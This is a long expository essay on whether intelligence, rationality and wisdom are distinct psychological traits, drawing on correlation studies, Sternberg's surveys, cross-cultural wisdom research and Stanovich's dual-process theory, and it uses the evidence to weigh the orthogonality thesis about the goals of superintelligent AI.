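# Intelligence, rationality and wisdom as separate psychological traits, and whether capable AI must be wise

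## Three traits, and how psychologists test whether they are separate

Everyday speech often treats intelligence, rationality and wisdom as one quality. For about forty years, psychologists have studied whether they are one trait or several by surveying how people use the words, correlating test scores and running experiments. Their results bear on a dispute about what goals an artificial intelligence (AI) far more capable than any human would have.

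Some people expect a truly intelligent machine to see that a foolish or harmful goal is not worth pursuing. If it can work out mathematics and physics, they argue, it can also work out what is worth doing. Others hold that intelligence and goals can vary independently. *Orthogonality*, a page in the online supplement to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, gives the example of a machine that makes tiny titanium cubes. It might do very well in a written ethics exam and still choose whatever action produced the most cubes.

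The claim that intelligence and goals are independent is called the orthogonality thesis, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom gave it its standard form in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). According to the thesis, almost any level of intelligence can in principle be combined with almost any final goal, meaning a goal an agent pursues for its own sake. The thesis is about which agents are possible, and leaves open which are likely and how hard it would be to build one whose goals humans would approve of.

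None of that mentions human beings, yet both sides argue from them. *Bostrom on Superintelligence* (2014), a commentary on Bostrom's argument, says people expect wisdom and benevolence to come with intelligence because of how they commonly picture intelligent humans. Stuart Armstrong, who defends the thesis in *General Purpose Intelligence*, begins with famous scientists and mathematicians, whose ethics ranged from humanitarian (Darwin) through vindictive (Newton) to murderous (Ted Kaczynski). He calls human minds "our only real model of general intelligence". His list is weak evidence because he chose the names to show a spread, and a spread would appear whether intelligence and good character were unrelated or moderately related. Psychologists have measured many more people and selected them more carefully.

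### Working definitions

Intelligence, as psychologists test it, is the ability people show on cognitive tasks such as defining words, completing patterns and holding strings of digits in memory. *What intelligence tests miss* (Stanovich and West, 2014) distinguishes two kinds of rationality. Instrumental rationality is taking the appropriate action given one's goals and beliefs, and epistemic rationality is holding beliefs in proportion to the evidence.

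A well-known puzzle shows how an intelligent person can fail to reason well. A bat and a ball cost £1.10 together, and the bat costs £1 more than the ball. Many people answer that the ball costs 10 pence, but that would bring the total to £1.20. The right answer is 5 pence. Stanovich and West report that Shane Frederick, who devised the test that includes this puzzle, found in 2005 that large numbers of students at MIT, Princeton and Harvard got it wrong. Those students could certainly do the sum, but they did not stop to check it. One missed puzzle hardly makes a person irrational, but it does show that what people are able to do can differ from what they are inclined to do. Psychologists call such an inclination a thinking disposition.

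Wisdom is the hardest of the three to define. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science describes it as sound judgement in complex situations, with components that include awareness of the limits of one's knowledge, attention to other perspectives, control of one's emotions and a balance between competing interests. Kaczynski, a gifted mathematician who killed three people with home-made bombs and evaded capture for some seventeen years, had intelligence without wisdom by any such definition. He arguably had a good deal of instrumental rationality too. Researchers disagree about some of what wisdom contains. The encyclopedia gives the example of empathy, which some count as part of wisdom and others as a separate trait. Wisdom defined by compassion could easily correlate differently with intelligence than wisdom defined by knowledge of life.

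Bostrom uses "intelligence" differently from the psychologists. He means skill at prediction, planning and means-ends reasoning, which he roughly equates with instrumental rationality. A Harvard student who answers 10 pence is highly intelligent by the psychologists' measure but, on that one item, less so by Bostrom's. Findings about IQ scores therefore don't apply directly to the orthogonality thesis.

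### Correlation, and what distorts it

Most of the human evidence consists of correlations (r), which measure how closely two sets of scores rise and fall together. A correlation can range from −1 to 1, where 0 means there is no linear relation and 1 means either score predicts the other exactly. The square of r gives the shared variance, the proportion of the differences between people on one test that goes along with differences on the other. An r of .50 means 25% shared variance, and an r of .15 only about 2%. If both scores follow the bell curve, someone above average on one test has a 67% chance of being above average on the other when r is .50, and a 55% chance when r is .15.

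Any single sample gives only a rough estimate. If a study of 100 people finds an r of .15, the usual 95% interval for the true value runs from about −.05 to .34. Researchers therefore combine the results of many studies in a meta-analysis. This removes much of the error that comes from chance differences between samples, but it doesn't correct for bad tests.

The quality at issue is reliability. Hedge, Powell and Sumner (2017), in *The reliability paradox*, explain it as the extent to which a measure ranks individuals consistently, for instance on two occasions three weeks apart. A reliability of .60 means that 60% of the variance in scores reflects something other than measurement error. Error of this kind has no tendency to line up with anything, so it drags every correlation towards zero. Charles Spearman, the founder of the statistical study of intelligence, worked out a correction at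 the start of the twentieth century:

corrected r = observed r ÷ √(reliability of test 1 × reliability of test 2)

Suppose a wisdom measure with a reliability of .60 correlates at .15 with an intelligence test whose reliability is .80. The product of the reliabilities is .48, and its square root is about .69. Dividing .15 by .69 gives a corrected correlation of about .22. The correction raises shared variance from about 2% to 5%, so the relation is still weak. Even if the two tests measured exactly the same trait, researchers would expect to observe a correlation of only about .69.

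Spearman's correction works well with reliable tests but badly with noisy ones. Rouder, Kumar and Haaf (2023), in *Why many studies of individual differences with inhibition tasks may not localize correlations*, examined laboratory tasks such as the Stroop task, in which people name the ink colour of a word that spells out a different colour. Across 24 such tasks, they estimated that trial-to-trial noise was about eight times as large as the true differences between people. In a simulated group of 200 people whose true scores correlated at .78, realistic noise cut the observed correlation to .33. They then simulated a true correlation of .80 and applied Spearman's formula. The corrected values ranged from .38 to 1.72, and about a tenth exceeded 1, the highest possible correlation. They point out that adding participants does not reduce the downward bias in observed correlations, because the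 bias depends on how many trials each person completes. A large study with short, noisy tasks therefore gives a precise estimate that is too low.

Some researchers think wisdom varies with the situation, so that a person may judge wisely at work but foolishly at home. If they are right, two wisdom scores from the same person will differ partly because the person reasoned differently each time. Spearman's formula would treat that difference as error and correct for it. The corrected figure would then describe a person's average wisdom across situations, which may not be what a researcher wants to know.

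Restriction of range also lowers correlations. *The Six Challenges for Personality, Intelligence, Cognitive Skills, and Life Outcomes Research* gives the example of college students. Colleges have already turned away many people with low test scores, so students vary less in intelligence than the population does, and their intelligence correlates less with everything else. Researchers can correct for this using the ratio of the sample's standard deviation (the usual measure of how spread out scores are) to the population's. IQ scores have a standard deviation of 15 in the population. If it is 7.5 among students at a selective university, the ratio is 0.5, and by the rule in *Does IQ Really Predict Job Performance?* the correction doubles the correlation, so .15 becomes roughly .30. According to the same article, few original studies report the figures needed for the correction, so analysts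 extrapolate from other studies. They also have to decide which population to compare the sample with.

Noise and restricted range both make traits look more separate than they are. Anyone who concludes from a weak correlation that two traits are separate has to account for both.

### General intelligence and latent variables

People who do well on one cognitive test tend to do well on others, even when the tests look nothing alike. Psychologists call this pattern the positive manifold, and *Do Executive Attentional Processes Uniquely or Commonly Explain Psychometric g and Correlations in the Positive Manifold?* ranks it among the best-established findings in psychology. General intelligence, or g, is the factor that statistically accounts for these correlations. It typically accounts for 40–60% of the variance in intelligence tests, according to *Individual Differences in Attention and Intelligence*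 (Conway, Kovacs and colleagues, 2021). Most models place broad abilities below g, including fluid intelligence, the ability to reason through unfamiliar problems.

Researchers cannot observe g directly, so they treat it as a latent variable, a trait estimated from what several tests have in common. Random error in a vocabulary test is unrelated to random error in a pattern test, so an estimate based only on what the tests share excludes much of the error. Correlations between latent variables therefore tend to be higher than correlations between single tests, and readers comparing two studies need to know which kind each one reports.

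Tests of rational thinking, or of reasoning about life problems, are at least partly cognitive tests, so the positive manifold leads us to expect some positive correlation with intelligence. Even Stanovich and West, who have argued for decades that IQ tests leave out rational thinking, concede that researchers rarely find a cognitive process wholly independent of g. Whether the traits are separate depends on how large the correlation is, and on whether the part of the score that intelligence doesn't explain reflects a trait or just noise.

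### Convergent and discriminant validity

To answer that last question, psychologists rely on a method that Campbell and Fiske (1959) proposed in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*. Researchers measure several traits, each by several methods, and put all the correlations in one grid. Convergent validity requires that different methods of measuring the same trait agree. Discriminant validity requires that a measure of one trait not correlate too highly with measures of others, so a test can fail by agreeing too closely with a test it was meant to differ from.

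Campbell and Fiske's classic case of failure is "social intelligence". In 1936 R. L. Thorndike studied a test meant to measure it, alongside an ordinary test of mental alertness. Campbell and Fiske rearranged six of his ten subtests into their grid. The three social intelligence subtests (memory for names and faces, sense of humour, and recognition of mental states) correlated at .23 to .31 with one another and at .29 to .48 with the mental alertness subtests. The social subtests had, if anything, more in common with ordinary intelligence than with each other, and Campbell and Fiske concluded that the data wholly failed to establish social intelligence as a separate dimension. For wisdom to count as a trait distinct from intelligence, its measures must likewise correlate more strongly with one another than with IQ tests.

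The grid also shows how the method of measurement affects correlations. Campbell and Fiske reprint data from 1934 on the personality of schoolchildren. Classmates' ratings of courtesy correlated at .74 with their ratings of honesty, but at only .13 with a word-association test of courtesy. The ratings evidently captured mostly a general good or bad impression of the child. The same problem arises with wisdom, which some psychologists measure by asking people to describe themselves in a questionnaire, and others by rating people's answers to difficult life problems. Two questionnaires may agree because the same people flatter themselves on both. A wisdom questionnaire and an IQ test share no method, so a low correlation between them is weaker evidence than it looks that wisdom and intelligence are separate.

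*Throwing Out the Bathwater but Keeping the Baby*, written for the sixty-fifth anniversary of Campbell and Fiske's paper, proposes making the same comparisons between latent variables instead of observed scores, because random error then distorts the comparisons less.

### Four claims that "separate" can make

Writers who call intelligence, rationality and wisdom separate may mean that the words differ in meaning, that the traits correlate imperfectly, that they have different causes, or that one can exist without the others. Each claim needs its own kind of evidence, and evidence for one may not support the others.

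Whether two words differ in meaning depends on concepts and usage, so surveys of what people call intelligent or wise are relevant, as are imagined cases. Bostrom borrows one from the philosopher Derek Parfit, about a man who cares in the normal way about all his future pain except pain that will fall on a Tuesday. He would choose agony next Tuesday over a mild ache on Wednesday, yet he could plan flawlessly. Parfit thinks him irrational, and Bostrom replies that he need not be unintelligent, so the two words differ in meaning. But words can differ in meaning even if the traits they describe always occur together. "Animal with a heart" and "animal with a kidney" mean different things, but in the standard philosophical example they apply to exactly the same animals.

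Psychologists need test scores from many people to measure how strongly two traits correlate. An imperfect correlation alone is weak evidence that the traits are separate, since even two intelligence tests do not correlate perfectly. The evidence is stronger when the correlation remains well below 1 after correction for measurement error and restricted range, and when different measures of the same trait correlate well with each other.

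Causes are harder to identify, because a single pattern of correlations can fit several causal accounts, as the debate about g shows. In the most common account, g is a real attribute that causes people's scores on all the tests. Conway and colleagues instead defend process overlap theory, in which each test draws on many mental processes, different tests draw on overlapping sets of them, and g results from the overlap. In a third account, mutualism, abilities help one another to grow. *Mutualistic Coupling Between Vocabulary and Reasoning Supports Cognitive Development During Late Adolescence and Early Adulthood* reports on 785 people aged 14 to 25, of whom 566 took the tests twice, about a year and a half apart. Those who started with larger vocabularies gained more in reasoning, and those who started as better reasoners gained more in vocabulary. Mutualism predicted this pattern, but the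 competing models did not. Two abilities might therefore correlate strongly without having a common cause. To separate causes, researchers have to follow people over time, or try to change one trait and see whether the other changes too.

The claim closest to the orthogonality thesis is that one trait can exist without the other, and correlations are a poor guide to whether that is true. People with longer arms tend to have longer legs, yet an engineer could build a robot with long arms and short legs. A weak correlation can also mislead, because it can hide a dependence between traits. Wisdom might require some minimum of intelligence, so that nobody below the minimum is wise, but above it the two could be almost unrelated and the overall correlation quite low. Psychologists test for such minimums with necessary condition analysis. Even if wisdom did require a strict minimum of intelligence,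 intelligence without wisdom would still be possible, and that is the combination that matters in the dispute about AI.

Whether intelligence and a given motivation can occur together is also a separate question from how likely they are to do so. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects that Armstrong's wording can be read in two ways. It could mean that very few pairings of high intelligence and motivation are impossible, or that high intelligence is about equally likely to come with any motivation. Armstrong argues for the first claim. One clear case is enough to show that a pairing is possible, and a brilliant person with terrible aims is such a case in humans. Judging likelihood requires knowing how often pairings occur and what produces them, which in people means using samples and correlations. Machines are produced differently, so a frequency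 measured in people applies to them only if the same causes are at work in both.

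## Surveys of what people mean by intelligent, rational and wise

Psychologists survey people to find out what they mean by "intelligent", "rational" and "wise". One group lists behaviours of an ideally intelligent or wise person. A second group rates how characteristic each behaviour is of the ideal, or sorts the behaviours into piles that seem to belong together. The researcher then uses a statistical procedure to find which behaviours cluster, and names each cluster. Together the clusters describe an implicit theory, the unstated conception of a trait that people use when they call someone intelligent or wise.

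The psychologist Vivian Clayton applied an early form of the method to wisdom in 1975. She gave adults in three age groups twelve words, including "experienced", "empathetic", "intelligent" and "knowledgeable", and asked how similar each pair was. Multidimensional scaling turned the answers into distances, much as one could redraw a map from a table of mileages between towns. Sternberg (1985) reports in *Implicit Theories of Intelligence, Creativity, and Wisdom* that two dimensions, which Clayton called affective and reflective, appeared in every age group. Older participants seemed to draw finer distinctions among the words.

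Sternberg, Conway, Ketron and Bernstein (1981) studied "intelligent" in a similar way, with ratings from both laypeople and experts on intelligence, and the two groups largely agreed. Laypeople's ratings fell into three factors, which the researchers named practical problem-solving ability, verbal ability and social competence. Social competence included accepting others for what they are and admitting mistakes, which would fit a description of a wise person just as well. Someone who uses "intelligent" this broadly may therefore assume that a superintelligent machine would admit its mistakes.

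### How closely the ideals of intelligence and wisdom overlap

By 1985 psychologists had well-established IQ tests but no widely accepted test of wisdom. Sternberg, who later proposed a "balance theory" of wisdom, thought people's ordinary conceptions could help guide theory-building. He wrote to professors of art, business, philosophy and physics at American universities and asked them to list behaviours characteristic of an ideally intelligent, creative or wise person in their field. Only 97 people (17%) replied. Seventeen New Haven residents who had answered a newspaper advertisement made the same lists for people in general. Sternberg kept the behaviours that were listed at least twice. Most answers repeated one another, so he judged that the low reply rate had done little harm to the lists.

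In his first experiment, Sternberg sent each field's list to 200 professors in that field and asked them to rate how characteristic each behaviour was of each ideal, from 1 to 9. Between 32.5% and 42.5% replied. Thirty New Haven laypeople rated the general list. He averaged the ratings within each group and correlated them.

| Group | Raters | Behaviours | Intelligence and wisdom | Intelligence and creativity | Creativity and wisdom |
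|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laypeople | 30 | 156 | .75 | .33 | .27 |
| Art | 65 | 119 | .78 | .55 | .48 |
| Physics | 85 | 138 | .68 | .64 | .14 |
| Business | 70 | 131 | .51 | .29 | −.24 |
| Philosophy | 65 | 107 | .42 | .56 | .37 |

These correlations are calculated across behaviours, not people. The laypeople's .75 means that, across 156 behaviours, those rated higher for the ideally intelligent person also tended to be rated higher for the ideally wise person. The calculation used no measurements of anyone's actual intelligence or wisdom, so the figure does not show that intelligent people tend to be wise, and it is not comparable with a correlation between an IQ test and a wisdom test.

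The size of the correlation also depends on which behaviours were listed. Sternberg had asked for behaviours of ideal people, so nearly all of those listed were admirable in some way. If he had added "loses his temper over trifles", raters would presumably have given it low marks for both ideals, which would have raised the correlation. The professors' lists also differed from field to field, so opinion alone can't explain the gap between the artists' .78 and the philosophers' .42. Still, the philosophers described two rather different people. Their ideally intelligent colleague follows complex arguments, finds subtle mistakes in them and comes up with counterexamples. Their ideally wise colleague has balanced judgement and a sense of justice, resists fads and doesn't become obsessed with a single theory.

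In the second experiment, Sternberg asked 40 Yale students to sort the 40 behaviours that laypeople had rated most characteristic of a wise person, grouping those "likely to be found together" in a person. The students did not know what the behaviours had in common. Sternberg repeated the task with the top 40 behaviours for intelligence and for creativity. Three dimensions accounted for 87% of the variance in the wisdom sortings, and each had a distinct cluster of behaviours at either end.

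The strongest dimension ran from reasoning ability to what Sternberg called sagacity. The reasoning end covered having a logical mind, solving problems well and knowing a huge amount. The sagacity end covered showing concern for others, considering advice, being fair, listening well and knowing oneself. The second dimension had learning from ideas and surroundings at one end and judgement, which included thinking before speaking and taking the long view, at the other. The third had making good use of experience and information at one end and perspicacity, such as reading between the lines, at the other.

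More than half of the behaviours at the practical problem-solving end of the main intelligence dimension also appeared at the reasoning end of the main wisdom dimension. The ideals of intelligence and wisdom therefore share a core of clear thinking, to which wisdom mostly adds sagacity. The students put reasoning and sagacity at opposite ends of the wisdom dimension, so they did not expect to find the two together especially often in one person, even though laypeople had rated both as marks of wisdom.

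People apply these ideals when they judge individuals. In the fourth experiment, 40 New Haven adults read 54 invented letters of recommendation, each made up of a few sentences such as "He has good problem-solving ability", and rated the person described for intelligence, creativity and wisdom. Sternberg predicted the ratings by averaging the marks that laypeople had earlier given to the behaviours in each letter. His predictions correlated at .89 with the ratings of intelligence and at .96 with those of wisdom. But the ratings of intelligence and wisdom correlated with each other at .94, so the raters barely distinguished the two. The letters gave them little information, and a person described with a lot of praise tends to get high marks for every trait.

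### Test scores and resemblance to the ideal

Sternberg's third experiment was the only one of the four to include ability tests, and its results look very different. Thirty New Haven adults took a nonverbal test of g, the Embedded Figures Test (finding simple shapes hidden in complex ones) and two tests of social intelligence. They also rated themselves on the behaviours from the lay list. Sternberg correlated each person's self-ratings with laypeople's ratings of the ideally intelligent person, and again with those of the ideally wise person, to measure how closely their self-ratings matched each ideal. He then correlated these resemblance scores with the test scores.

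| Test | Resemblance to the intelligent ideal | Resemblance to the wise ideal |
|---|---|---|
| Cattell test of g | .48 | −.01 |
| Embedded Figures Test | .54 | −.14 |
| George Washington Social Intelligence Test | −.06 | .38 |
| Chapin Social Insight Test | .43 | .46 |

Laypeople's ratings of the ideally intelligent person and the ideally wise person had correlated at .75. Yet people who described themselves as resembling the intelligent ideal did better on the test of general intelligence (g), and those who described themselves as resembling the wise ideal did not.

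The two findings are compatible because one compares descriptions and the other compares people. Suppose football fans rated a long list of qualities for the ideal goalkeeper and the ideal striker. Fitness, quick reactions, courage and discipline would score high for both, so the two sets of ratings would correlate strongly. But nearly all professional players have those qualities and would differ mostly in the skills the two roles don't share, so a player's goalkeeping ability might still be a poor guide to their scoring ability. The same could be true of intelligence and wisdom if the people closest to the wise ideal stand out more for listening and fairness than for logic.

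Sternberg argued that each resemblance score correlated with the tests he expected and not with the others, which he took as evidence of convergent and discriminant validity. But the Chapin test correlated about equally with both ideals, and only the George Washington test separated wisdom from intelligence in the direction he predicted. The social intelligence test that Campbell and Fiske examined also failed, which is another reason not to assume that a test labelled "social intelligence" measures it.

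The sample is also very small, at 30 people. The 95% interval around −.01 runs from about −.37 to .35, so a moderate positive relation between resemblance to the wise ideal and g would fit the data. The interval around .38 runs from about .02 to .65. Sternberg does not report how the two resemblance scores correlated with each other, which would have been the most direct comparison of the traits as people see them in themselves.

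Self-ratings bring a separate problem. A resemblance score is a correlation, so it reflects the pattern of a person's ratings, not their overall level, and adding two points to every behaviour doesn't change it. But someone who sincerely and wrongly believes he is a good listener raises his score a good deal. The −.01 correlation shows at most that g is unrelated to describing oneself as wise, and the data don't establish whether intelligent people behave more wisely.

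### Perceived wisdom in other cultures

Sternberg warned that his results came from one culture at one time. A much larger study, *Dimensions of wisdom perception across twelve countries on five continents* (Rudnev, Barrett and colleagues, 2024), has since surveyed views of wisdom in many countries (twelve according to its title, eleven according to its methods section). Its participants were about 2,700 people in 16 samples, including university students in Canada and Peru, Zulu speakers in South Africa and Meitei people in India. The researchers recruited people they could easily reach, so the samples don't represent whole populations.

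Participants compared ten people facing a difficult choice with no clear right or wrong answer: a scientist, a doctor, a teacher, a politician, a religious person, a fair person, people aged 12, 45 and 75, and the participant. Each participant compared one of the ten with the other nine on 19 characteristics, such as thinking logically and caring for others' feelings, for up to 171 comparisons. Afterwards they rated how wise, knowledgeable and understanding each person was. The researchers dropped three characteristics that fitted poorly and analysed the other 16.

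Rudnev and colleagues found two dimensions in all eight cultural regions. The first, reflective orientation, covers thinking before acting, thinking logically, controlling one's emotions and applying past experience. The second, socio-emotional awareness, covers care for others' feelings, attention to their perspectives and recognising that one might be wrong. These look much like Clayton's reflective and affective dimensions and Sternberg's reasoning and sagacity, partly because the 19 characteristics were chosen from earlier work on wisdom. The researchers conclude only that there are at least two dimensions.

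Ratings of wisdom correlated more strongly with reflective orientation (.47) than with socio-emotional awareness (.23). When the researchers put both into one model, the coefficient for reflective orientation was .51 and that for socio-emotional awareness fell to −.15. This means that when two people seemed equally reflective, participants tended to rate the more caring one as slightly less wise. For example, they saw the scientist and the teacher as about equally reflective and the teacher as more socially aware, yet they rated the scientist wiser. Social awareness added a little to perceived wisdom only among people who seemed most reflective. The negative coefficient calls for some caution because the two dimensions correlated at .69, so it describes the unusual people who seem more caring than their apparent reflectiveness would predict. It was not statistically significant in North America,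 South America or Morocco.

Rudnev and colleagues suggest that reflectiveness is necessary for being seen as wise. Their model is consistent with this, but it does not test whether a minimum level of reflectiveness is strictly required, and it concerns who is seen as wise rather than who is wise. Reflective orientation also differs from intelligence. It includes thinking before acting and controlling one's emotions, which are closer to thinking dispositions, and a person of ordinary IQ could be strong in both.

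The participants rated themselves as less reflective than six of the nine other people they rated, but as more socially and emotionally aware than six of the nine. This pattern held in most regions. If people tend to overrate their own concern for others, the self-rated resemblance to the wise ideal in Sternberg's third experiment partly measures that tendency.

### Rational and reasonable

Sternberg's lists included "has rationality: ability to reason clearly" as a mark of both the intelligent and the wise person. Economists and decision theorists use "rational" more narrowly, to mean instrumentally rational. In *Folk standards of sound judgment*, Grossmann, Eibach and colleagues (2020) asked whether ordinary speakers also use the word this way, and whether they use "reasonable" for a second standard.

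In the first study, 239 Americans recruited online listed three characteristics of people who behave rationally and three of people who behave reasonably. "Rational" and "reasonable" were each among the most common descriptions of the other kind of person, and participants described both kinds as thoughtful, calm and intelligent. But they more often called rational people logical, analytical and unemotional, and reasonable people honest, kind and fair. They also mentioned intelligence significantly more often when describing rational people. In a second study of 241 participants, people expected a rational person to search every option for the best one, and a reasonable person to be more willing to settle for an acceptable one.

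Published language shows the same division. Grossmann and colleagues took the 100 nouns that most often follow "rational" and the 100 that most often follow "reasonable" in over five billion words of online news. Coders who did not know the hypothesis classed 33% of the nouns after "rational" as abstract or focused on the individual, against 6% after "reasonable". They classed 40% of the nouns after "reasonable" as depending on context (as in "reasonable precaution"), against 4% after "rational". The researchers found similar differences in Spanish, Portuguese and Russian. In American soap operas, the difference in individual focus was smaller, 36% against 23%, and could have been due to chance.

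People also expect a reasonable person to behave differently from a rational one. In the Dictator Game, one player decides how much of $10 to share with an anonymous stranger, who has to accept it. Participants expected a reasonable person to share 7 to 20% more than a rational one. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, each of two players does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. Of 387 participants, 303 expected a reasonable person to cooperate, and only 190 expected a rational person to.

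However, people distinguish being reasonable from being kind. When one player cooperated in the first round and the other defected, participants thought it reasonable, but not kind, for the first player to retaliate in the second. Across several games and disputes, people generally preferred a rational agent to act for them and a reasonable one to act for the other side.

Wording had much less effect on what people did themselves. In an experiment with 1,116 participants, some recalled a time they had acted reasonably and others a time they had acted rationally, and then all played the Dictator Game. Those who recalled acting reasonably offered $4.28 on average, and those who recalled acting rationally offered $3.96. In Pakistan, rural barterers and street merchants expected reasonable people to give more than rational people, as the North Americans had. Among bank managers, the difference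 was not statistically significant. *Metajudgment*, a later review of research on such standards in several societies, treats rationality versus reasonableness as one of the dimensions the standards share, alongside intuition versus deliberation.

What laypeople mean by "rational" is thus close to instrumental rationality, and to "intelligence" in Bostrom's sense. The machine that uses everything to make titanium cubes could be perfectly rational by this standard, but few people would call it reasonable. It is less certain that "reasonable" is close to "wise". Being reasonable resembles sagacity in that both involve attention to other people and to circumstances, but Grossmann and colleagues did not ask participants about wisdom.

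### Whether people see AI systems as wise

Surveys about AI have asked related questions about intelligence, experience and morality. *Research Community Perspectives on "Intelligence" and Large Language Models* (2025) reports a survey in which researchers were generally sceptical that systems such as ChatGPT were intelligent, though less so about future systems built on similar technology. Respondents whose research goals included creating intelligent systems were more willing to call the existing ones intelligent. The systems they considered are now well over a year old, and opinions may have changed since.

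In *The influence of mental state attributions on trust in large language models*, about 400 participants gave ChatGPT average scores of about 58 to 60 for intelligence but only 11 to 14 for experience, broadly the capacity to feel and be conscious. Scores did not differ significantly between participants who rated ChatGPT before receiving its advice and those who rated it afterwards. The accuracy of the advice also made no significant difference, and its correlation with perceived intelligence was just .05.

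Rudnev and colleagues note that their socio-emotional dimension resembles the "experience" that people attribute to minds. If so, people probably see systems like ChatGPT as much more clever than caring. In the cross-cultural study, only people who seemed high on both dimensions received the highest ratings for wisdom, so most users probably don't consider ChatGPT very wise. This is a guess based on two studies that asked different questions, and a direct survey could easily overturn it.

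Morality is the part of wisdom that matters most in the dispute about powerful machines. In *Is an Intelligent Machine a Moral Machine?*, Myers and Everett describe inferring that a machine is moral from its intelligence as an apparent misconception. They ran nine preregistered studies, with 3,895 participants in total, to test whether people make this inference. In one condition, participants read that experts expect AI to become far more intelligent than the most intelligent human, with intelligence explained as high-level reasoning, acquiring new information and solving problems. This definition matters because laypeople in 1981 counted admitting mistakes as part of being intelligent. Without a definition, participants who expect an intelligent machine to behave well might only be reporting what "intelligent" means to them.

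### What usage can settle

Most people use "wise" to mean reasoning well, caring about others, being open to advice and having a sense of one's own limits. In this ordinary sense, a being that reasoned superbly but lacked the other traits would not be wise, however intelligent it was. Anyone who claims that a sufficiently capable AI must be wise in this sense is claiming that a being that reasons well enough will also have the other traits. Surveys of how people use the word can settle what it means, but they can't establish this claim, because it is about how minds work.

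It is also doubtful that the meaning of "wise" guarantees that a wise person reasons well. The psychologist Ulric Neisser argued in 1979 that the concept "intelligent person" is organised around a prototype, so people count as intelligent to the extent that they resemble an ideal. If "wise" works the same way, no single feature is required, and a person with poor logic but exceptional sagacity might still count as wise.

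Some of the survey questions were about which qualities occur together. For example, the Yale students sorted behaviours by how likely they were to occur together in one person. People may be right about this because they have known many others. But a general good impression of someone raises every rating, as it did when schoolchildren rated their classmates. Sternberg warned that people's notions of these traits could be wrong. He wrote that an account of an implicit theory succeeds if it captures what people believe, whereas a theory of the trait itself has to explain how people perform.

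## Stanovich's theory of why intelligent people can think irrationally

The psychologist Keith Stanovich has spent more than thirty years studying how people reason and why intelligent people often reason badly. In 1993 he coined the word "dysrationalia", by analogy with "dyslexia". In Scientific American's *Rational and Irrational Thought*, he defines it as "the inability to think and behave rationally despite having adequate intelligence". Orbiter's *Why Do Smart People Do Dumb Things?* includes his favourite sort of example, the financial crisis of 2008, in which highly intelligent people traded toxic mortgage securities and homebuyers expected their houses to double in value every three years.

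The term "dysrationalia" makes sense only if thinking dispositions are not part of intelligence. Baron (2018), in *Individual Mental Abilities vs. the World's Problems*, includes them in intelligence, so by his definition a trader who never questions a comfortable assumption is less intelligent for it. He and Stanovich could still agree completely about what the trader did wrong. Stanovich keeps the narrower definition because it matches what IQ tests measure.

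### Three kinds of processing

Stanovich starts from the distinction between fast, intuitive thinking and slow, deliberate thinking, which Daniel Kahneman made famous in *Thinking, Fast and Slow*. Evans and Stanovich (2013), in *Dual-Process Theories of Higher Cognition*, call these Type 1 and Type 2 processing. Type 1 processes are autonomous, so they run whenever something triggers them. For example, a literate person who glances at a billboard reads it whether they want to or not. Unlike Type 1 processing, Type 2 processing needs working memory, the small store that holds information while it is in use. Type 2 processing also makes hypothetical thinking possible. In their account, Type 1 processing supplies a default answer, which stands unless Type 2 processing intervenes.

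Hypothetical thinking requires what Stanovich calls cognitive decoupling, which means keeping an imagined situation separate from the real one. A child does this when pretending that a banana is a telephone, and an adult does it when wondering what would happen if she resigned. It takes effort. In the Beautiful Minds interview *Rationality, Bias, Politics, and AI*, Stanovich conjectures that tests of fluid intelligence mainly measure how well people can sustain this separation.

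He then divides Type 2 processing in two, which gives three "minds" in all:

- The autonomous mind is the whole collection of Type 1 processes, including emotional reactions, learned associations and rules that a person has practised until they are automatic.
- The algorithmic mind is the capacity to hold back a default answer and sustain the decoupled thinking that might replace it.
- The reflective mind consists of a person's goals, beliefs and thinking dispositions, which determine whether they stop to question the default answer at all.

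In Stanovich's theory, the autonomous, reflective and algorithmic minds all affect how someone handles a problem with a tempting wrong answer. The autonomous mind produces that answer automatically. People with a reflective tendency to question it may stop to do so, while others simply give it. Those who stop still need enough algorithmic capacity to suppress the tempting answer while they work out another.

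IQ tests measure mainly the algorithmic mind. In *Overcoming Miserly Processing*, a chapter first published in 2016, Stanovich (2020) points out that IQ tests obviously call for effort. The instructions remove most ambiguity, and the questions seldom have an attractive wrong answer, so test-takers don't have to notice for themselves that they need to think harder. Everyday problems rarely make that need so clear. Ability and habit can also differ at work. Sackett, Zedeck and Fogli found in 1988 that supermarket cashiers' top speed at processing items correlated only weakly with their normal speed. Ability and habit can't be completely separate, since someone who habitually checks their work will probably score slightly higher on an IQ test.

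### Two worked problems

The bat and ball problem takes very little capacity to solve. Let *b* be the price of the ball in pounds. The bat costs £1 more, so its price is *b* + 1, and together they cost £1.10:

*b* + (*b* + 1) = 1.10

2*b* = 0.10

*b* = 0.05

The ball costs 5 pence and the bat £1.05. The students at MIT, Princeton and Harvard who answered 10 pence could easily have done the algebra. They probably went wrong in the reflective mind, by not questioning an answer that seemed obvious because £1.10 splits neatly into £1 and 10 pence.

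Stanovich and West give a second problem that depends much more on knowledge. A virus infects 1 in every 1,000 people. A test for it detects every infected person but also gives a positive result for 5% of people who don't have the virus. A randomly chosen person tests positive. How likely is this person to have the virus?

The most common answer is 95%. The correct answer is about 2%, as one can see by imagining 1,000 people taking the test:

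- 1 person has the virus and tests positive.
- 999 people don't have it, and about 50 of them (5% of 999) test positive anyway.
- So about 51 people test positive, and only 1 of them has the virus. One in 51 is about 2%.

Psychologists call such whole-number counts natural frequencies. Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence, gives the same result:

P(virus | positive) = (0.001 × 1) ÷ (0.001 × 1 + 0.999 × 0.05) ≈ 0.02

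People who answer 95% have probably confused the chance that a healthy person tests negative, which is 95%, with the chance that a person who tests positive is ill. They have ignored the base rate, which is how common the virus is. Both medical staff and laypeople make this mistake. Thinking for longer won't necessarily help, because someone who has never learned that base rates matter has no reason to doubt the answer.

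### Where the reasoning fails

Stanovich classifies the most common errors by which of three requirements the person failed to meet. To get past a tempting wrong answer, a person must have the relevant knowledge (which he calls "mindware"), notice that the tempting answer conflicts with it, and override that answer. Each step depends on the one before it, because people can't notice a conflict with knowledge they lack, and they won't try to override an answer unless they notice the conflict.

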